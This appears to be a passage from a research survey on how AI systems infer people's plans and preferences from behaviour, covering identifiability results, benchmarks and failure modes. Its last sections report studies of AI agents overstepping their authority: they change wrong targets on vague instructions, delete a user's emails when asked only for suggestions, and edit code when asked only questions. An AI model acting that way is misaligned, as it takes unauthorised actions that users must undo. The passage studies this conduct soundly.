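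This part of the study didn't measure preferences, because everyone was trying to land between the flags. It also compared help only with no help. The help reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a program that merely slowed it down might have achieved some of the same improvement. The tests of Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which also allows for bad planning, scored the goals it inferred rather than preferences.

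### Learning how people plan from data

Each of these methods assumes a particular kind of imperfect planning, and the wrong assumption can do harm. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, underestimates the work at two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An assistant that attributes every mistake to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

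Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the person's way of planning from data, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a plan. In one version, they trained the network on tasks where they knew the rewards, until it planned as the person did. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward function for each new task until the network reproduced the person's behaviour. In another version, they knew none of the rewards and assumed that the person planned nearly optimally. They needed either some known rewards or this assumption because, if people could plan in any way, every reward function would fit every behaviour.

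The simulated people in the tests included naive and sophisticated planners, people who were over- or underconfident about risks, and people who looked only a few steps ahead. Learning how they planned made the inferred rewards more accurate than assuming the wrong bias did. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, and its errors reduced accuracy much more than learning the biases improved it. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall.

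This is the most direct evidence against modelling plans in detail, but it comes from a flexible method that had to learn nearly everything from scratch. The successful methods in the taxi and grid worlds had much less to learn, because their designers had already decided what kind of mistake to look for. Shah and colleagues also recommend a middle course, combining data with known human biases. They expected their method to improve with better planning networks, so the size of the loss may be specific to the networks of 2019.

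### Inferring the intention before acting

More recent studies examine whether an assistant serves people better if it works out what they want as a separate step. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this on HandMeThat, a text-based household benchmark. In one scene, a person has been putting books in a box and asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The robot should look for another book.

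The table shows how often each of three small trained models did what the person wanted. The first produced the robot's actions directly from the request and the person's earlier actions. The second named the object the person wanted before producing the actions. The third inferred the person's subgoal, such as having all the books in the box, before naming the object.

| Difficulty | Straight to actions | Object first | Subgoal, then object |
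|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: the request is clear | 77.7% | 89.0% | 72.0% |
| Level 2: earlier actions settle it | 55.3% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Level 3: the choice of words also matters | 36.3% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Level 4: the evidence leaves several objects possible | 38.3% | 42.7% | 51.0% |

Naming the object helped at every level. Also inferring the subgoal helped only at Level 4, where the person might want any of several fruits for a picnic and the robot has to rely on what people usually choose. It made results worse at Level 1, where the request is clear without knowing the plan.

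However, the comparison changes more than the plan model, because Wan and colleagues trained the two more elaborate models in separate stages and the simple one in a single stage. When they trained every model in a single stage, naming the object still raised the Level 2 score from 55.3% to 73.7%, but adding the subgoal lowered it to 66.7% and made almost no difference at Level 4 (41.3% to 42.0%). Once the subgoal model has inferred a subgoal, it stops using the person's earlier actions, so it has no way to correct a wrong subgoal. This may be why it does badly on easy requests.

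GPT-4 Turbo, whose instructions listed the same steps, improved from 17% to 20% at Level 4 when it also inferred the subgoal, but fell from 80% to 77% at Level 1. These small differences could be due to chance. All the scores measure whether the robot handed over the right thing, so they don't show whether it learned a preference it could use later.

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can carry a preference to a new situation. Its benchmark contains 290 household preferences. Some are about where things go, such as putting fruit on the bed, and others are about the order of tasks, such as cleaning surfaces before putting things on them. The agent sees three recordings of someone's behaviour in simulated homes, then gets a vague instruction in a different home.

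The agent planned under three conditions: with no explicit preference, with a preference it had inferred and written down, and with the true preference supplied. The table shows how many actions someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn the agent's plan into the right one. The right plans were about 16 actions long for placement and 36 for order. GPT-5.5 read logs of the behaviour, while Gemini 3.1 Pro watched video of it.

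| Condition | GPT-5.5, placement | GPT-5.5, order | Gemini, placement | Gemini, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit preference | 6.1 | 21.9 | 8.7 | 24.5 |
| Inferred preference | 2.4 | 12.5 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| True preference | 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

The agents could nearly always follow a placement preference once they knew it, so most of their errors came from failing to infer it. GPT-5.5 named the right placement preference 92% of the time and Gemini 63%. GPT-5.5 still got 82% right without seeing any recorded behaviour, so common sense accounts for much of its accuracy. The recordings mattered much more for order preferences, where its accuracy fell from 78% to 19% without them.

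Writing the preference down explains less of the improvement than the table suggests. When Xu and colleagues simply told Gemini to think about the person's preference before planning, its average error fell from 16.6 to 10.1. Having Gemini state the preference as a separate step lowered the error further, to 8.2. But the prompt for that step also gave the agent a list of every possible preference to choose from, whereas the ordinary planning prompt listed none.

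The study separates inferring a preference from acting on it, but it doesn't model plans. A program generated the behaviour from the preferences, so anything the simulated person did regularly was a preference by design. A real person might put fruit on the bed because the paint on the table was still wet. An agent that had learned to look only for preferences would mistake this for one, and the benchmark wouldn't penalise it.

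### Short-term intent and lasting preference

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a system for chat assistants, comes closer to separating the two. It keeps five written hypotheses about what a user wants from the current conversation, such as short answers with practical detail. Each time the user picks one of several responses, a language model estimates how likely that choice was under each hypothesis, and the system reweights the hypotheses by Bayes' rule.

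At the end of the conversation, the system merges these short-term hypotheses into a long-term store, where each has a topic label. The weight of the new evidence is

$$\alpha = (1 - e^{-n})\sqrt{1 - H}$$

where $n$ is the number of informative choices and $H$ runs from 0, when one hypothesis has all the weight, to 1, when all five are equal. After five choices with $H$ at 0.5, the conversation gets a weight of 0.70. After one choice with $H$ at 0.9, it gets 0.20.

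This formula measures the amount of evidence, not whether it will still apply next week. Someone writing a eulogy may choose the most solemn response ten times in a row, which would give the conversation a weight close to 1. The system relies on its topic labels to avoid using the same solemn tone when that person plans a holiday.

Shen and colleagues tested the system on 50 users from PRISM, a collection of real people's choices between chatbot responses. They also removed one part of the system at a time. "Alignment" in the table is how closely the assistant's own response resembled the one the user chose, minus how closely it resembled the most similar response they rejected. The scores are averages for choices after the twentieth.

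| Version | Choices predicted | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.4% | 0.07 |
| Short-term hypotheses copied straight into the store | 54.6% | 0.11 |
| No long-term store | 54.9% | 0.03 |
| No topic labels | 55.7% | −0.05 |
| No filter for uninformative choices | 50.5% | 0.09 |
| Earlier method that keeps a running summary | 54.4% | −0.14 |

The version that copies short-term hypotheses straight into the store comes closest to testing whether keeping intent and preference separate helps. It predicted fewer choices correctly than the full system, but its responses were closer to what users chose. The 50 users made only 1,206 choices, so at most about 200 came after a user's twentieth, and differences of a few points could be due to chance.

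The filter made the largest difference to prediction. It ignores about half of all turns, including greetings and those where one response was simply worse than the others. An observer can apparently gain a lot by recognising that a choice has little to do with the user's tastes, even without working out what the choice was for.

The short-term hypotheses are also mostly about the style and content of responses. They contain no steps or subgoals, so they aren't plans. On PersonaMem-v2, whose users are simulated, the full system again predicted choices better than the best earlier method (38% against 30%), but it was slightly worse at describing the user's long-term profile.

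### Personalisation with no model of the plan

If plans differ from one conversation to the next, an observer might not need to model them at all, because their effects could average out. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, rely on this idea. In each past conversation, their method compares the language model's internal activity during its first response with its activity after the user has asked for changes. It averages the differences over all of the user's conversations:

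$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \left(h_s^{\text{after}} - h_s^{\text{before}}\right)$$

When the user asks something new, the method adds a multiple of $v$ to the model's internal activity. A user may ask for a shorter answer because they are busy that afternoon, but a user who asks for one in every conversation probably prefers short answers.

In tests with 40 simulated users and new topics, the best version raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's Elo rating from 1,364 to 1,605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. The larger Qwen3 model improved by about as much. Using another user's $v$ or reversing the sign of $v$ worked less well, so the improvement depended on something specific to the user.

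UPSHIFT is good evidence that personalisation can improve without a plan model, but weaker evidence that a plan model would add nothing, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two. Their simulated users also discussed randomly chosen trending topics, so no plan lasted from one conversation to the next. A student who spends three months preparing for an exam might ask for full derivations every time, and averaging would make this look like a lasting preference. The simulated users were built from LinkedIn profiles that didn't include how they liked their answers, and a language model that had read the profile judged the responses. The method may therefore have learned what a language model predicts someone with a given profile, such as an accountant, would like.

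### People who are still finding out what they like

Early choices can also mislead an observer when a person is still finding out what they like. Someone new to a film service may watch a western just to see whether they like westerns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove results about what an observer can learn from such a person. The paper contains no experiments.

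If we assume only that the person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero, an observer can take the person's last choice to be the best one and, over time, do almost as well as the person. But no method is guaranteed to learn how the person values the alternatives. A viewer who watches only thrillers might love them and dislike everything else, or might be equally happy with any film.

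The observer can learn more if the person follows the Boltzmann-rational rule and their estimates of what they like become accurate over time. It then only has to count. If $p(a)$ is the share of times the person chose $a$, the estimated reward is

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log p(a) - \text{average of } \log p \text{ over all the choices}\big)$$

up to a constant. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and a viewer watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. The estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96.

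This method doesn't model the viewer's exploration. It works in the long run because the early experiments make up a shrinking share of the record. If the viewer's total error grows with the square root of the number of films, the observer needs a hundred times as many films to cut the effect of the experiments to a tenth. An observer that recognised a western as an experiment could presumably learn faster, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't examine this.

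The result is also weaker for plans than for single choices. When each action affects what the person can do next, counting recovers $Q$ rather than the reward, so the observer still couldn't distinguish the traveller with a sister in Lisbon from one who enjoys long stops.

### Which comparisons isolate the plan model

No study in the table uses real people whose preferences are known independently and shows that modelling their plans makes the learned preferences more accurate. The taxi world, the Wikipedia game and the simulated test of false beliefs come closest to changing only the model of planning. However, the taxi world and the false-belief test use simulated people who plan as the method assumes, and the Wikipedia game measures goals rather than preferences. Evans and colleagues also change only the model, but they have no known preferences to check it against. The other studies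 change several things at once or don't model a plan.

| Study | What the model added | What the study scored | Without it | With it | What else differed or limits the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Filan, taxi world | Routines | Probability of the true reward function | Under 0.03 | 0.55 | Simulated driver planned as assumed |
| Cundy and Filan, Wikipedia game | Routines | Goal, out of two | 62% | 66% | Goals assigned by the game |
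| Evans and colleagues | Temptation and false beliefs | Agreement with people's judgments | Favours doughnuts | 59% for the café | No known right answer |
| Reddy and colleagues, simulation | False beliefs about controls | Quality of the inferred reward function | Failed | Succeeded | Extra tasks with known goals |
| Reddy and colleagues, 12 players | False beliefs about controls | Successful landings | Fewer | More | Compared help with no help |
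| Shah and colleagues | A learned way of planning | Accuracy of the inferred rewards | Better overall | Worse overall | Exact planner replaced by an approximate one |
| Wan and colleagues, Level 4 | The person's subgoal | Right object handed over | 42.7% | 51.0% | Earlier actions dropped; gain nearly vanished under other training |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | A written preference, no plan | Average errors in the agent's plan | 14.0 | 7.5 | List of possible preferences in the prompt |
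| Shen and colleagues | Gradual merging of short-term intent into long-term preferences | Next choice | 54.6% | 61.4% | About 200 choices; alignment got worse |
| Wang and colleagues | A direction averaged over conversations, no plan | Elo rating from a simulated user | 1,364 | 1,605 | No comparison with a plan model |

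## Can behaviour alone separate plans from preferences?

The observers in these experiments had limited records of what people did. Whether a person's preferences are identifiable from an unlimited record depends on what the observer already knows about how the person plans. Enough varied behaviour removes nearly all the ambiguity that matters if the observer knows that the person plans perfectly, but no amount of behaviour will reveal what the person values if the observer knows nothing about how they plan.

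### When the person plans perfectly

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. Suppose someone buys flour and bakes a cake, and an observer considers two explanations:

| | Reward for buying flour | Reward for baking the cake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cake | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Likes buying flour | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Staying at home is worth 0, so a rational person buys the flour and bakes the cake in either case. If the oven breaks, only the person who likes buying flour still goes to the shop.

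Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who can freely choose the person's environments needs only a small number of them to remove all ambiguity of this kind. The remaining ambiguity is mostly about the scale and zero point of the rewards. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices everywhere as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are the first set with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 3. (Subtracting a constant would matter in Knox and colleagues' driving game, where reaching the destination ends the trip.) The observer also can't rule out that the person values every state equally, since any behaviour would then be optimal.

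Most observers have to take the environment as they find it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much ambiguity a single environment leaves. Their person follows a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational rule, and the observer knows the person's whole policy $\pi$, their $\beta$ and their discount factor $\gamma$. The observer can then pick any number $v(s)$ for the long-run value of each state, and exactly one reward function will fit:

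$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward function contains 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 100 are the values of the states, so the behaviour leaves open how much of a state's appeal comes from what follows it. For the person buying flour, that is the difference between a means and an end.

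Cao and colleagues also prove that observing someone in a second, sufficiently different environment determines their reward function up to a constant. So does observing them act on the same rewards with two different discount factors, if the observer knows both factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where the observer doesn't know them. In a toy problem with two experts who shared a reward function, every pair of discount factors tested had a reward function that explained both experts perfectly. About 40% of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. A discount factor is part of how a person plans, so an observer who is wrong about the planning can still explain the behaviour by also being wrong about the reward.

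### When the person could plan in any way

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops all assumptions about planning. It describes a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person values. The planner $p$ is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The paper assumes the best case for the observer, who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

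Suppose a student revises every evening and passes an exam. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | The student, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | $R$, which favours passing | Revises in order to pass |
| Anti-rational, always choosing the worst action | $-R$, which favours failing | Wants to fail and goes about it in the worst possible way |
| Indifferent, acting the same whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Revises but wants nothing |
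| Greedy, looking only at the next action | 1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else | Enjoys each evening's revision for its own sake |

The second pair fits because the two reversals cancel out. If $-p$ is the planner that responds to any reward function as $p$ would to its negative, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. The fourth pair is the extreme case of the shopping assistant's mistake about flour, because under it the student values every step and has no plan.

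Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Observing the person in more environments can't help, because the planner can specify what the person does in each of them. A system that acts on one of these reward functions also has no useful guarantee, because whatever it does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is implies what ought to be.

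### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Scientists also face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. An anti-rational student seems a needlessly complicated idea, so a preference for simplicity might be expected to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it doesn't. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue as follows:

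1. Any pair that fits also produces the policy, because a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into the indifferent pair or the greedy pair. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing both halves of a pair takes only two minus signs. So simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.
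4. The pair that people would recognise as correct is more complex than the policy, because it also says which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is.

Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the correct pair needs 50 more bits (about six characters of text) than the indifferent one, it starts out roughly a million billion times less probable. Observing behaviour can't reverse this, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

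The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as flipping a sign or finding the highest score take little code. Someone could invent a language in which a single 0 stands for the correct pair, but they would first have to know that pair.

The fourth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgments of rationality are intricate and variable. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a correct pair would have to include the strength of this effect for chocolate and for wine. People in different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and nobody has found a simple formula for deriving values from behaviour.

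This evidence suggests that the correct pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest description of the policy. If people's brains contain goals and a planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain the correct pair. The indifferent and greedy pairs would then take slightly longer programs, which would have to build them from the correct pair. The correct pair would be the simplest, but only by the few bits needed to build the others, and using a different reasonable programming language could reverse so small a difference. The third step doesn't depend on the conjecture and is enough to show that simplicity is an unreliable guide.

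### Which parts of behaviour are mistakes?

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from a practical direction. In his "easy goal inference problem", an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

The table is enough for imitating the person, but an assistant meant to do better than them has to know which of their actions not to copy. A more accurate model of behaviour doesn't help, because even a perfect one reproduces every mistake. Christiano therefore thinks the model of mistakes is the main part of the problem. He also doubts it would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, since people's decisions come from many interacting processes rather than from a rational planner with noise added.

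In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a fairly simple model of mistakes makes a large difference. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or wait. She loses slightly more utility the later she finishes, so a fully rational person would do the work on the first day or never. Alice writes the paper on the last possible day.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two inference models on this record. One assumed that Alice was rational apart from random errors. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that the paper was worth less to her than the work. Once she finished, it attributed the whole nine-day record to a high rate of error and returned roughly to its starting estimate. The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, as Evans and colleagues' model of temptation does, and never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

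A small calculation shows how someone who cares can behave like this. Suppose doing the work is worth −1 to Alice, the paper is worth 2.5 and benefits her a day after the work, and she divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1+d$. Working today is worth $-1 + 2.5/2$, or 0.25. Working tomorrow seems to be worth $-1/2 + 2.5/3$, or 0.33, so she puts it off. The comparison comes out the same way every day until the ninth, when the alternative to working is to get nothing.

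Allowing for procrastination prevents a confident mistake but doesn't necessarily reveal the reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally contains too little information to determine the best policy for them.

Alice eventually does the work, but Steinhardt and Evans's other example, Bob, is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health effects, or may think he would start again whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including many that will never arise. Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments.

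Bob may prefer to smoke and be wrong about his own preferences, as some smokers may be. But to conclude this, we also have to assume something about which of his actions and words to trust, and his smoking can't show whether that assumption is right.

### What could supply the missing information?

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they specify what counts as roughly rational and which preferences are likely. The Boltzmann-rational rule is one, and it immediately excludes the anti-rational student. Weak assumptions exclude less than they seem to. For example, a rule against very simple planners and very simple rewards would exclude the indifferent and greedy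 pairs, but not a pair that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest. Strong assumptions can exclude the correct pair, and even small errors in them can have serious consequences.

Language models may already contain many of these assumptions, because they are trained on text in which people constantly explain one another's behaviour. A model trained on thousands of accounts of addiction will include Bob wanting to stop among its possible explanations. A designer who uses the model as a prior is still assuming that people's explanations of each other are mostly right, so the impossibility result still holds. The assumption looks useful for ordinary preferences, such as the household ones that GPT-5.5 mostly predicted correctly without any data on behaviour. It is riskier for unusual people, and where common explanations are wrong or vary between cultures. GPT-4o's mistake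 about Gelpí and colleagues' office worker was of this kind.

An observer can also learn how a person plans from a task whose reward it already knows. In chess, for example, a win scores 1 and a loss −1, so the observer can study how someone plans their moves and apply what it learns to other tasks. Reddy and colleagues used this approach to learn about mistaken beliefs, and Shah and colleagues used it to learn about biases. It works only if people plan in the same way in both settings, and someone who thinks many moves ahead at chess may not plan far ahead for a pension.

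The known reward is also an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent bets confidently, and she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want him to win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. Opposite preferences, combined with different beliefs, lead to the same call. An observer who could read her decision procedure as a computer program could check whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner. But the observer would still have to know what each part of the program stood for, which is much harder with a brain.

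The observer could also rely on what people say about their plans. In the formal argument, speech is more behaviour, so the indifferent planner can explain it too, since under that planner Bob would say he wants to stop whatever his preferences were. To learn from what people say, an observer therefore has to assume that they are usually honest and know their own minds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions. Statements about plans are probably more reliable than statements about values, because later behaviour can contradict them. If a traveller says they are stopping in Lisbon to see a sister, an observer can check whether they avoid long stops in other cities.

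In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that combining several kinds of feedback helps only if one kind resolves an ambiguity that another leaves. They find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same. Suppose a bus is on time half the time. Someone who values a punctual trip at 10 and a late one at 0 will take it as often as someone who values each at 5. If the bus becomes punctual 90% of the time, it is worth 9 to the first person and still 5 to the second, and no one could have predicted this difference from records of the old trips.

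Asking people to compare a punctual trip with a late one would settle this if we knew how they judge the trips. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough comparisons of short clips determine the reward for everything that can happen, provided people judge only the reward inside each clip and make errors at exactly the rate the Boltzmann rule predicts. Knox and colleagues' drivers didn't seem to judge clips that way, so here too the missing information comes from an assumption about the person.

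*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who learns by trying options, and an observer who sees the user's choices but not how they turn out, and who can also intervene. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 40% of the time, and a diner mistakes half of all bad meals for good ones. The diner experiences good meals 70% of the time, and so chooses restaurants exactly as an unbiased diner would in a town where 70% of that restaurant's meals really were good. No method that uses only the choices can tell these two diners apart better than chance.

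Biechy and colleagues prove that deliberately causing a run of bad results can expose confirmation bias, in which people dismiss bad results more readily the surer they already are. After several bad meals at a restaurant, a biased diner keeps going back when an unbiased one would have given up. The test fails for a diner who overlooks some good meals but always notices bad ones, because they see a run of bad meals just as an unbiased diner does. It also works only because the observer is choosing between two specified kinds of diner, rather than among all possible planners. An assistant would also need a very good reason to ruin several of its user's dinners to learn about them. An observer that can see how the meals turned out may not need to intervene.

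If the ambiguity remains, a system can still try to act well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the best worst-case result across the reward functions that fit the feedback. This is sensible when those functions are fairly similar. But if they include both $R$ and $-R$, anything that helps under one does equal harm under the other, so the safest choice is an action worth nothing under either. The method therefore needs assumptions about planning before it can be useful.

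### Inferring plans in practice

The impossibility result limits what behaviour can establish without assumptions about planning, but it doesn't rule out inferring a plan. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction about personal archives. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions, any method that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive is. The paper adds that this doesn't make it impossible to learn someone's preferences, but more records of the same kind can't supply identifying information that is missing from the archive.

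An observer that assumes people are roughly rational can resolve most of the confusions between plans and tastes in earlier sections by observing more situations. For example, the traveller with a sister in Lisbon and the traveller who enjoys long stops behave differently in Frankfurt, and Alice's reason for eating vegetables becomes clear when a healthy ice cream comes on the market. Bob's smoking and the pantry owner's Doritos are harder because the question is whether the behaviour is a mistake, and observing more situations may not answer that.

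Economists have long worked with the easier kind of case. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their choices under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then predicted what they would do under taxes Denmark had never tried. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, which estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The model had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Route choice is an easier case because drivers know their options fairly well, their mistakes are mostly small, and a navigation app usually has their destination. Christiano expects the approach to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing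 a city or running a company.

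## What goes wrong when the inferred plan is wrong?

An observer that infers plans has to assume something about how people plan, and behaviour alone can't show whether that assumption is right, so the observer will get some plans wrong. It may not have considered the person's real plan, or may settle on a guess too early. The person may change the plan, or may not want help with it. The observer's guess can also change what the person does next, which can make a wrong guess look right.

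### The real plan isn't on the list

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu and colleagues, 2020) studies robot arms that learn from people's pushes. In one case, a person pushes the arm to keep it away from their body. The robot has no hypothesis about distance from people, so it interprets the push as a preference about the table.

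Tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this mistake because, as with a list of candidate goals, the probabilities don't show when the right hypothesis is missing. Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot also estimate how well its hypotheses explain each push, and learn less from a push that none of them explains.

A robot can learn less from a correction that fits all its hypotheses badly by lowering $\beta$, the measure of how consistent the person is. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person wants the arm lower over the table or doesn't care about its height. A sideways push that also moves the arm down a little fits the first hypothesis better by 2 points. With $\beta$ at 1, the robot becomes 88% sure that the person wants the arm lower. But someone who wanted that would have pushed straight down, so even the better hypothesis fits badly. If the robot lowers $\beta$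 to 0.1, the probability rises only to 55%.

The robot then avoids learning something false, but it still doesn't learn to keep its distance, and the person will have to push it again. The remedy also works only when the wrong hypotheses fit the person's behavior badly. In the Lisbon example, a love of long stops predicts the booking just as well as a visit to a sister does, so an assistant that had never considered a sister would have no sign that its explanation might be wrong.

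### Settling too early

Even if the real plan is among those the observer is considering, the observer may act before there is enough evidence to tell it from the others. For this reason, MindZero's household helper saved people less time when it could hold only one hypothesis.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents make this mistake when managing software systems. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository. Each task comes in 32 wordings, which all call for the same action but vary in how clearly they state it, how exactly they identify its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The researchers tested five combinations of model and agent software, with requests for confirmation switched off.

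| | Target named exactly | Target described most vaguely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| When it acted: did only the right thing | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| When it acted: changed a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| When it acted: did more than the task needed | 31.4% | 87.0% |

(A single run can count in both of the last two rows.) When the instruction used a phrase like "the old one", agents acted only a little less often, but three-quarters of the time they changed the wrong thing. In the logs, they picked a plausible target from what they could see and went ahead. They were hardly more careful when a mistake could do more damage, acting in 65.5% of low-risk runs and 64.0% of high-risk ones.

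Depending on the combination, agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Two of the three models were small, so stronger models may do better.

### The plan has changed

An observer can identify a plan correctly and keep acting on it after the person has dropped it. Suppose someone has taken ten actions that were each four times as likely under plan A as under plan B, and then switches to B. If the observer assumes that plans never change, it needs ten actions that favour B just as strongly before it considers the two plans equally likely. If it allows a 5% chance of a switch before each action, it considers B more likely after two such actions.

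Assuming that a person's goals can change can also lead to wrong predictions. In Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, the model in which goals could change was poor at predicting routes from a new starting point, since there is no reason to expect a detour again if it was only a change of mind.

The same problem arises with instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on 44 documented cases in which AI agents exceeded their authority. One of the causes it lists is that an agent follows an old instruction that no longer applies, even though it could have found out that circumstances had changed. For example, a user trying to win a client may tell an assistant to accept every meeting the client proposes. If the assistant is still doing this a year after the client signed, it has failed to notice that the plan is finished.

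### The person doesn't want help

Zhang and colleagues also describe Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived and deleted some of the emails. Its choices were fine, since it deleted only promotions. It correctly inferred that Emily wanted a tidier inbox, but it missed that she planned to decide for herself what to remove. An observer can infer everything else about a plan correctly and still be wrong about who will do each step.

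Programmers have the same trouble with coding agents. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had an AI model play the user and continue 100 real coding sessions. In one version, this simulated user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. When it asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." DeepSeek changed files without being asked in 15 of the 100 sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra in 6 and Kimi K3 in 31.

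These counts include edits to comments and documentation, which a human checker didn't think should count, so the number of serious cases is probably lower. Some real users who ask "Wouldn't that create a duplicate?" also want the agent to fix the problem. But if the agent only answers, those users just have to send one more message, while if it edits several files without permission, the other users may have work to undo.

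### A guess that seems to confirm itself

Suppose an assistant is 50% sure that a user is training for a marathon, so it fills their news page with articles about running. The user clicks on one because there is little else to read. The assistant treats the click as a free choice from all the day's news, where a marathon runner would be four times as likely as other people to pick an article about running. After three such clicks, it is 98% sure. But anyone given this page would have clicked on a running article, so the assistant should still be only 50% sure.

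The assistant is wrong about which options the user had, and its own guess narrowed them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* cites a result by Freedman and colleagues that mistakes about a person's options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward. The smart pantry could make the same mistake when its owner finishes the large bags.

Asking for approval doesn't always correct a wrong guess. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of requests for permission. Many of those requests were presumably reasonable, but some users may approve out of habit. If users approve 95% of right guesses and 90% of wrong ones, an observer that starts out 50% confident in a guess should be only about 51% confident after an approval.

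Tests with simulated users can easily miss this failure. The simulated user in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has a fixed intention, but the researchers note that the way an agent frames a request might sway a real person.

### How accurate does the model of planning have to be?

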